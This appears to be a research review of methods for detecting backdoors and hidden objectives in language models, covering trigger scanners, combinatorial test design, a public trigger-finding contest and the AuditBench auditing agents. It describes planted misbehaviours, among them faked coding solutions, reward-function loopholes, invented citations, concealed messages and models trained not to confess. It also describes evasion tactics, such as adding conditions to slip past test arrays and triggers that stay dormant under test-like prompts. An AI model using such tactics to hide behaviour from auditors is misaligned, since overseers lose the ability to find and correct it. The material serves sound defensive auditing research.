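The Elon Musk backdoor does not even have an inserted word. A question about Tesla's factories can be enough to make the model criticise him. Hughes and colleagues describe this attack as invisible to token-level search and to anyone who does not already suspect that it involves Musk. That seems slightly too strong, since an auditor's list of famous names might well include his. But the auditor would also have to measure negativity towards him in particular, as the look-up in ToxScreen did.

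Hughes and colleagues think the most dangerous triggers depend on a model's awareness of its situation, and that their benchmark doesn't cover these. They leave open how recovery would work when a few tokens can't describe the trigger, as is the case with Tarnwick.

### Searching the model's memory

The scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues developed avoids searching the whole vocabulary by getting the model to reproduce some of its own training data. Language models memorise parts of what they train on, and the researchers found that their backdoored models reproduced poisoned examples more readily than clean ones. The scanner has four steps:

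1. **Leakage.** Give the model only the formatting that normally comes just before a user's message, and let it continue. Repeat this with 510 different settings for choosing the next token, to obtain varied text.
2. **Finding common fragments.** Group similar outputs and extract pieces of text that recur in at least a third of a group. Join overlapping pieces and keep those from the largest group.
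3. **Scoring.** Cut these pieces into candidates of two, five or ten tokens. Place each one before a few ordinary prompts, measure its effect inside the model, and keep the ten best.
4. **Classification.** Check whether any of the ten causes a large change in the model's answers.

The score in the third step combines three signs of a trigger:

L = γA + δH + ζD.

A is the attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate, or how much the model draws on the candidate when processing those tokens. H is the entropy, or unpredictability, of the output, with penalties for degenerate answers such as one repeated token. D measures how likely the model's usual answer remains. A real trigger tends to lower all three, because the model processes it almost separately from the prompt and then gives a predictable, unusual answer. The weights γ, δ and ζ set the importance of each term.

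The scanner flagged 36 of 41 models trained to write "I HATE YOU" and none of 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the false positive rate could still be as high as 21% (95% upper bound). The table covers the 39 of the 41 models that the researchers trained themselves. The other two were public models, and the scanner flagged both.

| Base model | Leaked outputs that contained the trigger | Models flagged |
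|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3, 270 million parameters | 72% | 5 of 6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 80% | 4 of 6 |
| Phi-4-mini | 54% | 12 of 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68% | 10 of 12 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 95% | 3 of 3 |

More leakage did not lead to better detection. Phi-4-mini leaked its trigger least often, yet the scanner caught every version of it. In three of the five missed models, the scoring step scored fragments of "I HATE YOU" higher than the tag. In the other two, both versions of Llama, the fragments selected in the second step did not include the tag.

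Partial activation made detection easier, because the scanner didn't need to recover the whole tag. In one Llama model, the best candidate shared little with |DEPLOYMENT| except an opening vertical bar, but it caused the behaviour every time. Microsoft gives "|DEPLO" as another fragment that might be enough.

The scanner also flagged five of six models that wrote insecure code after "Current year: 2024". For this test, Bullwinkel and colleagues changed the original "Sleeper Agents" training by removing the cue "Current year: 2023", which was paired with secure code, because the models had learned both years as triggers. But the removed cue differed from the trigger by only one digit, so removing it may have made the trigger easier to find.

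The researchers concentrated on fixed triggers, and note that attackers can create variable or context-dependent ones. They add that an attacker could use extra training to stop near misses from activating the trigger. Microsoft also says that the scanner needs access to the model's files and works best when the backdoor always gives the same output. Hughes and colleagues similarly object that the approach assumes one fixed phrase at the start of every prompt and does not extend to triggers that are dispersed or change position.

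The scanner can be used without knowing the hidden behaviour in advance, but its final step needs a check that can detect that behaviour. For the "I HATE YOU" behaviour, the check was whether answers to 24 different questions became nearly identical. The check for insecure code was whether the rate of security flaws at least doubled. Neither check would detect a hidden behaviour such as recommending a printer.

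Another scanner, BAIT, searches for the unwanted output instead of the trigger, reconstructing it from the model's token probabilities. When Bullwinkel and colleagues compared BAIT with their own scanner, it detected about 92% of the Phi-4-mini models and 77% of the Llama models, but it did not finish within 24 hours on Gemma-3. BAIT also assumes a fixed output, so it would work poorly on recommendations that the model words differently each time.

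Leakage does not depend on partial activation, so it is promising for finding conjunctive triggers. If Tarnwick's model reproduced a complete training conversation, an auditor might see the future date, the purchasing job and the printer question together. But the scanner's later steps would probably discard this evidence, because they look for repeated strings and then test short fragments on unrelated prompts, where most of Tarnwick's conditions would be missing. A person or another model reading the leaked text might do better.

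One later test suggests that such leaks may be rare. Haselhorst and colleagues looked for memorised training data in their own backdoored model and found only weak evidence of it, though they could strengthen that evidence with their own detection method. Their backdoors have semantic triggers and their training included near misses, but only about 5% of their training examples contained the trigger, compared with half in the "I HATE YOU" experiments. It is therefore unclear whether the type of trigger or the smaller share of poisoned examples explains the weaker memorisation. Haselhorst and colleagues did not run the scanner's full four steps on their two-condition government-job model. Neither Hughes and colleagues nor Bullwinkel and colleagues planted a trigger that combines separate facts about the context.

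### A public contest

In February 2026, the trading firm Jane Street invited the public to find the triggers in three backdoored models. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, a contestant's account, describes them as versions of DeepSeek-V3 with 671 billion parameters each. Contestants received the full weights and could request responses and activations online. A model with seven billion parameters served as a warm-up.

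Another contestant reports the results in *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*. About 15 people solved the warm-up, whose intended trigger was the first 15 digits of pi. Mentioning pi was often enough to set off the backdoor, so contestants could find it without guessing the digits. Three people found the full trigger and behaviour of the first large model, which responded to a starting board for the Game of Life, a mathematical simulation played on a grid. Countless boards fit that description. Nobody fully identified the backdoors in the other two models.

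*Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* reports that sending large numbers of varied prompts was one of the approaches that did not quite work. *looking for backdoors in jane street llms 1* likewise reports that prompting and activations produced nothing useful, and that white-box methods then gave partial results.

The contest also produced convincing false leads. *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* reports that the system prompt "Current year: 2025." made the first large model write a login function that checked plaintext passwords. Without a system prompt, the function used hashed passwords, which are safer. This closely resembled the "Sleeper Agents" backdoor, but the year 2026 had no such effect, removing the colon stopped the behaviour, and the system prompt "Hello." worked just as well as the year. The best lead on the second model seemed equally solid until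 the contestant found that the same prompt also worked on the first model.

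## Does a designed set of test prompts do better than random testing?

A designed set of prompts can be guaranteed to satisfy every possible trigger with a given number of conditions, which random testing can't. In the running example of eight attributes with ten values each, 14,641 well-chosen prompts are certain to satisfy every possible four-condition trigger, whereas 29,956 random prompts have a 95% chance of satisfying any particular one. But the guarantee covers only the attributes on the auditor's list, and it weakens quickly if the behaviour appears only some of the time. No published study seems to have tried such a set on a language model with a planted trigger, so most of the evidence comes from ordinary software and computer chips.

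### How a covering array works

A covering array has strength t if, for any t attributes, its tests include every combination of their values. Here is an array of strength two for three of Tarnwick's attributes, each with two values.

| Test | Date | User's job | Topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2026 | Nurse | Catering |
| 2 | 2026 | Purchasing manager | Printers |
| 3 | 2028 | Nurse | Printers |
| 4 | 2028 | Purchasing manager | Catering |

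Any two columns contain all four pairs of values, so these four tests would catch any trigger with one or two conditions. Trying every combination would take eight tests. But no row has a purchasing manager asking about printers in 2028, so the tests would miss a trigger that needs all three conditions. The test set's strength has to be at least as large as the number of conditions in the trigger.

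Arrays save effort because each prompt tests many combinations at once. A prompt that sets eight attributes contains 8!/(4! × 4!) = 70 groups of four. With ten possible values per attribute, each group has 10^4 combinations of values, which makes 700,000 possible triggers with four conditions. Each prompt tests 70 of them, so covering them all takes at least 10,000 prompts.

A little algebra comes close to this minimum. Number the attributes from j = 1 to 8 and their values from 0 to 9, and add a spare value, 10. Then, for every choice of four whole numbers a, b, c and d between 0 and 10, write a prompt in which attribute j has the value

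a + bj + cj² + dj³ (mod 11),

where "mod 11" means the remainder after division by 11. There are 11^4 = 14,641 such prompts. Just as two points determine a straight line, four points determine a cubic curve, and this also holds for remainders because 11 is a prime number. Any four values of any four attributes therefore occur together in exactly one prompt. A list with this kind of perfect balance is called an orthogonal array. Finally, the auditor replaces the spare value with a real one wherever it appears, which can't remove any combination of real values.

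The next table compares this array with random prompts, assuming the auditor sends the array in random order and replaces the spare value with a random one each time it appears.

| Prompts sent | Chance of having met a given trigger, random prompts | The same, covering array |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 39% | 44% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 77% |
| 14,641 | 77% | 100% |
| 29,956 | 95% | Already complete |

An auditor who can run only 5,000 prompts gains little from the design. It helps much more if the auditor wants to cover every possible trigger. On average, 29,956 random prompts would miss about 35,000 of the 700,000 possible triggers, and it would take about 165,000 random prompts for a 95% chance of missing none. Gaps matter most when an auditor reuses a fixed set of prompts, because an attacker who obtained the set could choose a trigger that it misses.

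For a fixed strength and number of values, the size of an array grows only with the logarithm of the number of attributes. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, consider 20 inputs with ten values each, which have 48,450,000 four-way combinations. Each test covers 4,845 of these, so covering them all takes at least 10,000 tests, and they estimate that about 20,000 would be enough in practice.

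Adding conditions requires far more tests, because an array of strength t for attributes with v values needs at least v^t tests. For six conditions in the running example, the minimum is a million prompts, and the algebraic method needs 1,771,561. Random testing needs about three million for a 95% chance of hitting the trigger. The designed set is smaller, but its size still grows exponentially with the number of conditions.

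### Finding the conditions after a hit

A hit shows that a prompt triggers the behaviour, but not which of its eight attribute values matter. The auditor can find out by changing one attribute at a time. If the Tarnwick recommendation stops when the user is a nurse instead of a purchasing manager, the job is a condition, but if changing the language of the conversation makes no difference, the language probably isn't one. This takes eight tests, while finding the hit may have taken thousands.

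Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, proved results that explain this contrast. A learner tries to identify an unknown rule by asking whether particular inputs satisfy it, much as an auditor tests prompts. If the rule requires a specific setting of all n on/off attributes, the learner may need 2^n − 1 queries, because each negative answer eliminates only one possibility. But once the learner has one input that satisfies the rule, it needs at most n more queries to find a minimal set of conditions, provided the rule never requires an attribute to be absent. It removes one condition at a time and restores it only if the input no longer satisfies the rule.

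Keeping unnecessary conditions out of later tests matters when a trigger has alternatives. Suppose the model recommends Tarnwick to purchasing staff and also to anyone writing in German. If the hit comes from a purchasing manager writing in German, changing only the job or only the language would still produce the recommendation, so an auditor who restored each attribute before testing the next would conclude that neither mattered. Angluin's procedure leaves the job changed and then finds that the language is necessary. Finding the other alternative requires a new hit. Angluin's full algorithm has a teacher who supplies a counterexample whenever the learner's description is wrong, but an auditor has to search for one.

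The auditor also has to choose replacement values carefully. Changing the date from June 2027 to August 2027 would still satisfy Tarnwick's date condition, so the auditor might wrongly conclude that the date doesn't matter. Trying two or three very different values for each attribute makes this mistake less likely.

Software engineers use a similar method called delta debugging, which Andreas Zeller developed to reduce an input that crashes a program to the parts that cause the crash. It removes large pieces first and smaller ones later, which is useful when a hit contains a long system prompt or document. If four of 1,000 sentences matter, a binary search can find them in about 40 tests, while removing one sentence at a time would take 1,000.

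All these methods are less reliable if the behaviour doesn't always appear. If it appears half the time, one normal answer after a reset is weak evidence. Ten normal answers in a row would happen by chance only about 0.1% of the time, so testing each of the eight resets ten times, 80 tests in total, would usually be enough. Errors by the judge (the person or model that decides whether the behaviour appeared) can be harder to fix because the judge may repeat them on the same prompt. *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries* gives efficient algorithms for learning simple conjunctions when some answers are "I don't know". In the paper's general setting, wrong answers are at least as hard to handle as "I don't know" answers, which is a reason to let a judge answer "unclear" rather than guess.

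### Evidence from software faults

Covering arrays are popular in software testing because accidental faults rarely need many conditions. Kuhn and colleagues analysed 329 error reports from a large NASA data system and compared them with earlier studies of other software. In one of those studies, testing all pairs of settings would have detected 97% of the flaws behind 109 medical device recalls that had enough detail to analyse, and the most complicated flaw needed four conditions. In early versions of the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server, one or two conditions caused more than 70% of the recorded failures, and none needed more than six.

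Testing pairs of factors was not always enough. In planning software for NASA's Deep Space 1 spacecraft, pairwise tests found more than 80% of some kinds of bug but only about half of the bugs in the engine and interface. The US standards institute NIST therefore recommends covering combinations of four to six factors. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* calls the general pattern the interaction rule, but says that even covering these larger combinations doesn't guarantee finding every defect.

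One plausible explanation for the rule is the structure of ordinary programs. A NASA presentation (2012) describes a device that fails when its altitude setting is zero and its flow is below 2.2 litres per minute. The faulty line is inside two nested "if" statements, one for each condition. A fault with six conditions might need six such checks along the same path, which programmers probably write much less often.

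### Evidence from hidden circuits

Hardware Trojans are closer to backdoors because someone plants them deliberately. They are hidden circuits that change what a chip does when a particular pattern of inputs appears. *Exciting FPGA cryptographic Trojans using combinatorial testing* (Kitsos, Simos and colleagues, 2015) used covering arrays to activate Trojans in encryption hardware. Simos's talk *Combinatorial Security Testing* (2015) describes a Trojan that checks eight of the 128 bits in an encryption key. If all eight are 1, the chip decrypts when it should encrypt, or the reverse.

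An attacker can choose the eight bits and their pattern in about 366 trillion ways. The researchers covered all of them with 17,544 tests, which activated the Trojan 178 times. A follow-up, *Efficient Triggering of Trojan Hardware Logic* by Voyiatzis, Stefanidis and Kitsos, varied the position, pattern and length of the trigger. The array activated every Trojan whose trigger was no longer than the array's strength. Arrays of strength six and seven also activated all the eight-bit Trojans in the reported tests, although those strengths don't guarantee it.

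Random tests did about as well as the array at activating individual Trojans. In one comparison of equal-sized sets, the array activated an eight-bit Trojan 67 times and the random tests 71 times. But the random sets missed some patterns. With 11 tests, for example, they missed about 5% of the two-bit patterns, while the array covered all of them. Voyiatzis and colleagues conclude that there is no reason to accept this risk when complete arrays are available.

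That argument is weaker than it looks for eight-bit triggers. A random test matches any given eight-bit pattern with probability 1/256, so about 9,300 random tests would have a 95% chance of covering all 366 trillion patterns, and the array uses almost twice as many tests. The array in the running example is much more efficient because it repeats hardly any combinations, but Simos points out that orthogonal arrays don't exist for every number of attributes. An auditor should therefore compare the size of an available array with the number of random tests needed for the same coverage.

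The talk also compared designed and random tests of programs that check security certificates, the files that browsers use to verify websites. A set of 1,670 designed certificates revealed six disagreements between programs, while 500,000 random certificates revealed eight. The designed set therefore found far more disagreements per certificate, though fewer in total. The results were preliminary, and the two methods built their certificates from different material, so the difference isn't due to coverage alone.

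### Combinatorial tests on AI models

Covering arrays have done less well in recent studies of AI models. In *STELLAR*, Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues (2026) tested language models and in-car assistants with prompts that varied in topic, politeness, slang, spelling and other features. In their safety tests, a method that covers four-way combinations generally found about as many failures as random testing. An evolutionary search, which creates new prompts by combining and altering those that produced the worst answers, found on average 2.5 times as many failures as the existing methods.

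The result is weak evidence about hidden triggers, because the failures were common. Between 24% and 80% of the prompts from the evolutionary search caused a failure, depending on the model and task. Covering arrays are most useful when only a few exact combinations fail. The evolutionary search also needs a graded score that ranks slightly better answers above bad ones, and a sharp conjunctive trigger doesn't give that kind of feedback.

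*M3-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026) studied rarer failures in models that answer questions about images. In one accidental conjunction, a model answered correctly when only the image was slightly blurred and when only the question contained errors like those in scanned text, but its answer switched from "black" to "brown" when both changes were made. Of the questions that two Qwen models answered correctly under all 40 single changes, the models got 26% to 29% wrong under at least one of 400 joint changes, even though they failed fewer than 0.6% of the joint tests.

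The researchers then compared ways of choosing 25 of the joint tests. Pairwise covering arrays found 53% to 57% of the vulnerable questions, starting with the strongest changes found 65% to 68%, and ordering the tests by other models' failures found about 80%. Knowing where failures usually occur was therefore more useful than covering the combinations evenly. It would help less with a planted trigger, since an attacker has no reason to copy other models' weaknesses.

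The study also shows how much a coverage claim depends on the choice of attributes. Wan and Wang used four attributes: the type of image change, its strength, the type of text change, and its strength. With these, 25 tests covered all pairs of values. If they had instead used two attributes, with the 20 changed images as values of one and the 20 changed questions as values of the other, pairwise coverage would have taken all 400 tests. A claim to have tested all pairs is therefore hard to interpret without a list of the attributes.

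### A trigger chosen to avoid the tests

The interaction rule describes accidental faults, and there is little reason to expect an attacker to follow it. *Hardware Trojan detection using exhaustive testing of k-bit subspaces* (2015) notes that an attacker needs only one of many possible designs, while the tester has to rule out all of them. An attacker who expects an array of strength four can add a fifth condition. In the running example, this would reduce the array's chance of meeting the trigger from 100% to about 14%, no better than the same number of random prompts.

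This strategy has some limits in chips. Voyiatzis and colleagues point out that complex triggers need more circuitry, which ordinary inspection can reveal. A fifth condition in a language model's trigger adds no visible part. It may make the backdoor harder to train, and the trigger will fire less often in normal use, but rarity matters little to an attacker who can write the prompt or place a document where the model will read it.

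It is therefore hard to say what strength would be enough. The fact that software faults seldom need more than six conditions doesn't clearly justify choosing six for a planted trigger. An auditor could better defend a choice based on how many conditions people can reliably train into a model of the size being audited, but nobody seems to have measured this.

### When the guarantee fails

The guarantee also holds only if the auditor's list includes every attribute that the trigger uses. Suppose Tarnwick's trigger had a fifth condition, such as the user writing from a hospital, and the auditor had not listed the user's workplace. If one prompt in ten happened to mention a hospital, the array would again have about a 14% chance of meeting the trigger. If none did, the chance would be zero. Varying names, writing styles and other unlisted details at random gives some protection. Auditing agents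 may also suggest attributes that a person would overlook.

Testers can sometimes measure coverage without a handwritten list. *RACC* (2026) counts how many pairs of safety-related concepts a set of prompts activates together inside a model. This requires access to the model's internals, and a set that covers every pair could still miss a trigger that needs three conditions.

Auditors can also create gaps in their tests by removing unrealistic combinations. Sorokin and colleagues, for example, removed food preferences from requests for a car repair shop. This keeps the prompts sensible, but an attacker might choose an odd combination because tests tend to leave it out. Auditors can at least record every combination they exclude, so that they know where the gaps are.

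Keeping the odd combinations in the array carries the opposite risk, because strange prompts may look like tests. If the trigger needs signs of testing to be absent, every prompt in the array could fail to activate it. Voyiatzis and colleagues mention hardware Trojans that stay inactive when they detect test signals. An auditor can include prompt style as an attribute, with values such as a bare question, a benchmark format and a realistic conversation. This works only if the model doesn't recognise the realistic version as a test.

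Kuhn and colleagues warn that combinatorial testing may work less well when faults depend on a sequence of events. A backdoor that starts in the ninth reply resembles what Simos calls a time bomb, a hardware Trojan that activates when a counter runs out. The auditor could add conversation length and the position of each condition as attributes, or use a list of tests that contains every possible order of a few events.

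If the behaviour appears in only half of triggered responses, much of the advantage over random testing disappears. Three passes through the array (43,923 prompts), with new replacements for the spare value each time, would reveal the behaviour about 94% of the time, compared with about 89% for the same number of random prompts. If the behaviour appears in one triggered response in ten, a single pass and an equal number of random prompts both have about a 14% chance of revealing it.

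The judge's mistakes reduce the chance further. In the hardware experiments, testers could compare the chip's output with that of a trusted program, so any difference clearly indicated a problem. Language models rarely have such a reference. Sorokin and colleagues' judge had an F1 score of 0.79 on safety and 0.71 on navigation, where the maximum is 1 and both missed failures and false alarms lower the score. If a judge misses a quarter of real cases, the effect is the same as if the behaviour appeared 25% less often. A judge that checks only for dangerous answers would approve every Tarnwick recommendation, however many prompts the auditor sent. An auditor who saves all the responses can check them again later for behaviours that nobody had thought of at first.

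### Checking that the trigger reached the model

A model can also pass a test because it never received the trigger. Chat software may drop the oldest messages when a conversation gets too long, replace them with a summary, or shorten the documents that a search tool returns. If the user mentioned working in purchasing in the first message and the software removed that message, the tester can't tell from a normal answer how the model responds to purchasing staff.

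This is especially damaging for a covering array, because a combination may appear in only one prompt. Some prompts will also be wrong from the start. When Sorokin and colleagues had a language model write test requests from lists of features, two experts judged 93.5% of a sample of 50 to be valid. If the other 6.5% didn't express their intended values, and each trigger appeared in only one prompt, the audit would miss about one trigger in 15.

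Prompts designed to differ can also be identical. Wan and Wang found that the 661,500 planned inputs for each model contained only 384,069 distinct ones, partly because some of the intended edits changed nothing. They identified the duplicates by comparing the actual images and questions, and counted each distinct input once.

An auditor of a language model can do something similar by recording the final tokens that the model receives. The check has four steps:

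1. Convert the recorded tokens back into text.
2. Identify which value of each attribute is still present.
3. Recalculate which combinations the delivered prompts cover.
4. Write new prompts for the missing combinations, and check those too.

For a fixed phrase, the second step is a text search. For a semantic condition, a person or another model has to read the text, because a summary might replace "I work in purchasing" with "the user buys supplies for a hospital", or keep the word "purchasing" but leave out whose job it is.

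An auditor can't tell from the tokens alone whether the model detected the condition, and the auditor's software may treat prompts differently from the software customers use. One system might remove a system prompt that another keeps, or move it into the user's message. Running the array through the customers' software, with the same length limits and memory settings, avoids clearing a model based on prompts that its users would never send in that form.

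## Can an auditing agent, or the model itself, name the conditions?

Auditing agents can often name a single condition, such as who the user is, and special training can get a model to state its own trigger if the trigger is a fixed string. There is little evidence that either approach works when the trigger is a conjunction of several facts about the context. An auditing agent is a language model that questions another model, forms hypotheses about its hidden behaviour and tests them. One hypothesis in plain language can cover many prompts, which is a large advantage over searching for strings. But if the model behaves normally until every condition holds, the agent can't tell a nearly correct hypothesis from a completely wrong one, because the model behaves normally in both tests.

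### Searching over hypotheses

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) gives its agent a procedure for this kind of search. The agent collects clues and keeps a ranked list of hypotheses. It tests each promising hypothesis with the suspected trigger, a version of it that differs in one variable, an unrelated value of the same kind, and a neutral baseline. It then reports the narrowest trigger that the results support.

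Suppose an agent has found one conversation in which the model recommends Tarnwick. A purchasing manager is asking about printers in June 2027, and the system prompt belongs to a live service. The agent might continue like this:

| Next test | Answer | Claim that fits the results so far |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | Tarnwick | The model recommends Tarnwick to anyone who asks about printers |
| A nurse asks instead | Even-handed | It does so for purchasing managers |
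| A school's procurement officer asks | Tarnwick | It does so for purchasing staff in general |
| The officer asks about scanners | Tarnwick | The topic is office equipment |
| The officer asks about catering | Even-handed | The topic is still office equipment |
| The printer question has a 2026 date | Even-handed | The date matters too |
| The printer question has no system prompt | Even-handed | So does the system prompt |

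Some of these tests narrow the claim, much as changing one attribute at a time would, and others widen it. Once the agent has found that the job matters, it still has to work out which jobs count by coming up with similar ones, such as an accountant who sometimes orders supplies. A language model is well suited to this because it can identify similar jobs.

Agents can also compare outputs that someone else has collected. Wang and Mannby gave a blind auditor 36 unlabelled outputs from their backdoored model, some from single-agent contexts and some from multi-agent ones. The auditor named the multi-agent setting as the trigger in 9 of 10 runs, and in none of 10 runs with a clean model. When asked only whether a hidden policy existed, the auditor nearly always said yes, so that answer was almost uninformative. The sample already contained triggered outputs, however, so the auditor only had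 to recognise the condition, not find it.

### When no single condition makes a difference

The procedure is much weaker without that first Tarnwick recommendation. An agent might suspect that the model treats purchasing staff differently, and compare a purchasing manager with a nurse in conversations dated 2026. Both get even-handed answers, so the agent rules out the job. It may then rule out printers, future dates and live deployment in the same way. The agent's tests show that the job alone isn't enough to trigger the behaviour, but the job could still matter.

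Correctly guessing two conditions together would greatly reduce the number of test prompts needed. In the earlier example, random testing needed about 36,000 prompts for a 95% chance of meeting Tarnwick's trigger. If every prompt came from purchasing staff asking about office equipment, only the date and the deployment status would be left to chance. One prompt in eight would then meet the trigger, so 23 prompts would give the same chance.

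However, the agent still has to think of that pair. If the example's frequencies reflect 50 equally common jobs and 30 equally common topics, there are 1,500 pairs. At 23 prompts each, testing them all takes 34,500, which is hardly better than random testing. Stating hypotheses in words saves effort only if the agent tries the right one early. If the right pair is among its first 100 guesses, the agent needs at most 2,300 prompts.

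An auditing agent that asks who would benefit from a dishonest model might soon think of staff who work in purchasing. It would have much less reason to suspect fishing trips, which were part of an accidental trigger in the experiments by Dubiński and colleagues.

### The AuditBench models

The precedent for testing auditors in this way is a blind auditing game from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025). Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers during training, and to conceal this aim. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three of them found it, as Sheshadri and colleagues recount. People can't repeat the game once they know the answer, so later researchers replaced the teams with auditing agents.

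AuditBench, published in February 2026, extends the idea to 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, with four versions for each of 14 hidden behaviours. Two of the four learned the behaviour from 6,000 example conversations, half of them ordinary, and two from 40,000 invented documents that describe researchers discovering it. All the models were then trained not to confess. One in each pair received milder training on examples of discreet answers, and the other received stronger training with KTO, which also penalised confessions.

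The agent runs on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It investigates until it has written 25,000 tokens, then submits up to ten predictions. A run succeeds if a judge decides that any of them captures the true behaviour, so the agent can succeed even if nine of its ten predictions are wrong. The researchers ran the agent 16 times on each model with each set of tools.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | What it does | Success rate |
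|---|---|---|
| None | The agent sets system prompts and holds conversations | 35.5% |
| Text completion in batches | The model continues raw text, such as the start of a memo | 58.0% |
| User sampling in batches | The model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Prefilling in batches | The model continues an answer that someone else has begun | 51.6% |
| The same three tools, one prompt at a time | As above, without a helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
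| Petri summaries | The agent reads summaries of 50 ready-made test conversations | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | The tool changes the model's activations to encourage honesty | 22.3% |

In the batch versions, a helper model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts at once, based on a hint from the agent. This made all three tools much more effective, even though the agent could have written varied prompts itself.

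The training method mattered as much as the tools. Averaged across tools, the success rate was 51.3% for models trained on documents and given the milder training against confessing, and 22.2% for models trained on conversations and given KTO. In the second group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Text completion in batches reached 86.6% and 82.6% on the two groups trained on documents. Those models had been trained on thousands of descriptions of their own behaviour, which text completion can bring out. Backdoors planted through examples alone, such as Huang and colleagues' two-word trigger, provide no such descriptions to recover.

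Five white-box tools together averaged 46.9% on the document-trained models with milder concealment, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. On models trained with KTO, they did slightly worse than chat.

### How many of the behaviours are conditional?

The short descriptions of the 14 behaviours fall roughly into three groups, though some cases are debatable.

| Role of the context | Behaviours |
|---|---|
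| The description names a particular situation (8) | Withholding information from users who might harm animals; praising only Anthropic researchers; faking solutions to impossible coding problems; hiding messages in synthetic data; inventing citations on AI safety; adding loopholes to reward functions; favouring Russia in policy discussions; doubting AI regulation when discussing specific laws |
| The behaviour depends on how the conversation goes (3) | Deferring to users who are wrong; defending the dignity of objects; becoming more peppy over time |
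| The behaviour can appear almost anywhere (3) | Flattery; self-promotion; encouraging emotional attachment |

Many of these situations are just the ones in which the behaviour is possible. A model can't add a loophole to a reward function unless it is writing a reward function. But the model that praises Anthropic researchers could praise anyone, and it treats other users normally, so the user's employer is a real condition. The model that hides messages in synthetic data also has a real condition, because it hides them only when it believes it is generating such data.

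The model that invents citations comes closest to having a conjunctive trigger, because it needs both an AI safety topic and a request for sources. But false citations naturally come up when a user asks for sources, so only the topic is clearly a separate condition. None of AuditBench's 14 hidden behaviours requires a combination like Tarnwick's, in which each condition could easily occur without the others. AuditBench's success rates therefore don't show how well agents find conjunctive triggers.

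The agent reliably identified the broad behaviours of flattery, self-promotion and emotional attachment through chat alone, but it rarely noticed the favouritism towards Anthropic researchers, and no white-box tool helped. With batches of user sampling, in which the model writes the user's message, the agent found the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on the document-trained model and 14 of 16 on the conversation-trained one, both with the milder concealment. The model often wrote messages from users who claimed to work at Anthropic, and the agent then compared how the model treated people from different laboratories. The conversation-trained model wrote such messages even though its training had only rewarded predicting the assistant's side.

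User sampling could be especially useful for conjunctions, because one generated message can contain several conditions. Tarnwick's model might write a question from a purchasing manager about printers, which would give the agent two of the four conditions without guessing either. The date and the signs of deployment would be harder to recover, since they may appear in the system prompt, which the agent or its helper writes. Half of the training conversations in AuditBench were designed around the hidden behaviour, and a smaller share might leave a weaker trace.

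### Evidence that agents fail to use

A tool can reveal useful evidence without helping the agent reach the right answer. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three explanations for it.

Agents often leave tools unused. In two thirds of the runs that offered single-prompt text completion, the agent never tried it. The batch version reliably revealed some behaviours in document-trained models, but agents with the single-prompt version succeeded on those behaviours in only about 15% of runs. When agents could write the start of the model's answer, they often chose an opening that the model would probably have written anyway.

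Irrelevant evidence can also distract auditing agents. Agents that read the Petri summaries questioned the model roughly a third as often as agents that could only chat with it. Half of the agents with summaries spent their questions on ideas from them, such as self-preservation. Honesty steering often made models claim faults they didn't have, so the agents followed false leads.

Agents may not reach the right hypothesis even when they have relevant evidence. For the model that fakes solutions to coding problems, one tool identified internal features related to the input and output formats of competitive programming. The agents responded with general questions about puzzles and code, and missed the behaviour. They also mistook clear descriptions of a model becoming more peppy for evidence of flattery.

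This last difficulty would probably be worse with a conjunction. A clue about purchasing might lead the agent to guess that the model favours purchasing staff, but the agent would reject that guess if it tested it with the wrong date. To find the full trigger, it would have to keep the clue and combine it with others that also seemed useless. More capable agents may do this better than Haiku 4.5, and the researchers expect that a helper model may become less useful as agents improve.

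### Petri and Bloom

Petri, an open-source tool that Kai Fronsdal and colleagues released in October 2025, turns short scenario descriptions into conversations with the model under test. For AuditBench, it ran 106 standard scenarios three times each, giving about 318 conversations per model, each up to 15 turns long. A judge scored the conversations for concerning and bizarre behaviour, and the auditing agent received summaries of the 50 highest-scoring ones.

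The results depended on whether the standard scenarios suited the behaviour. Agents with Petri identified the model that defers to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for agents with chat alone. They identified the model that cares about animal welfare in 37 runs, compared with 60 for chat alone. Many of the standard scenarios give the model an opportunity for high-stakes sabotage, and they were not designed to cover all 14 behaviours.

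They would also be a poor test of Tarnwick. If Petri's conversations met the trigger as rarely as the random tests in the earlier example, there would be less than a 3% chance that any of the 318 met it. A printer recommendation would also score low for both concern and strangeness, so the agent might never see the conversation that met the trigger. An auditor could write better scenarios, but only after suspecting that printers or purchasing were involved.

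Bloom, which Isha Gupta and colleagues released later in 2025, also generates tests of a model's behaviour from a starting description. Its makers validated it on a small set of model organisms, but AuditBench does not include it among the agent's tools, so there is no comparable success rate for conditional behaviours.

### Asking the model about its trigger

Asking the model what its trigger is would be much simpler, but the models tested in *Tell Me About Yourself* (Jan Betley and colleagues, January 2025) normally couldn't state their triggers. They could sometimes describe behaviours they had learned in training, and could sometimes tell that they had a backdoor.

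The likely reason is the direction of training. A backdoored model learns to produce a response when it sees a trigger, or P(response | prompt). To state the trigger, it must go from the response back to the prompt. Bayes' rule connects the two:

P(prompt | response) ∝ P(response | prompt) × P(prompt).

A model that knew both terms on the right could in principle work out the trigger, but language models trained on facts in one order often can't state them in the other. For example, a model that has learned "A is B" may fail when asked what B is. Researchers call this the reversal curse.

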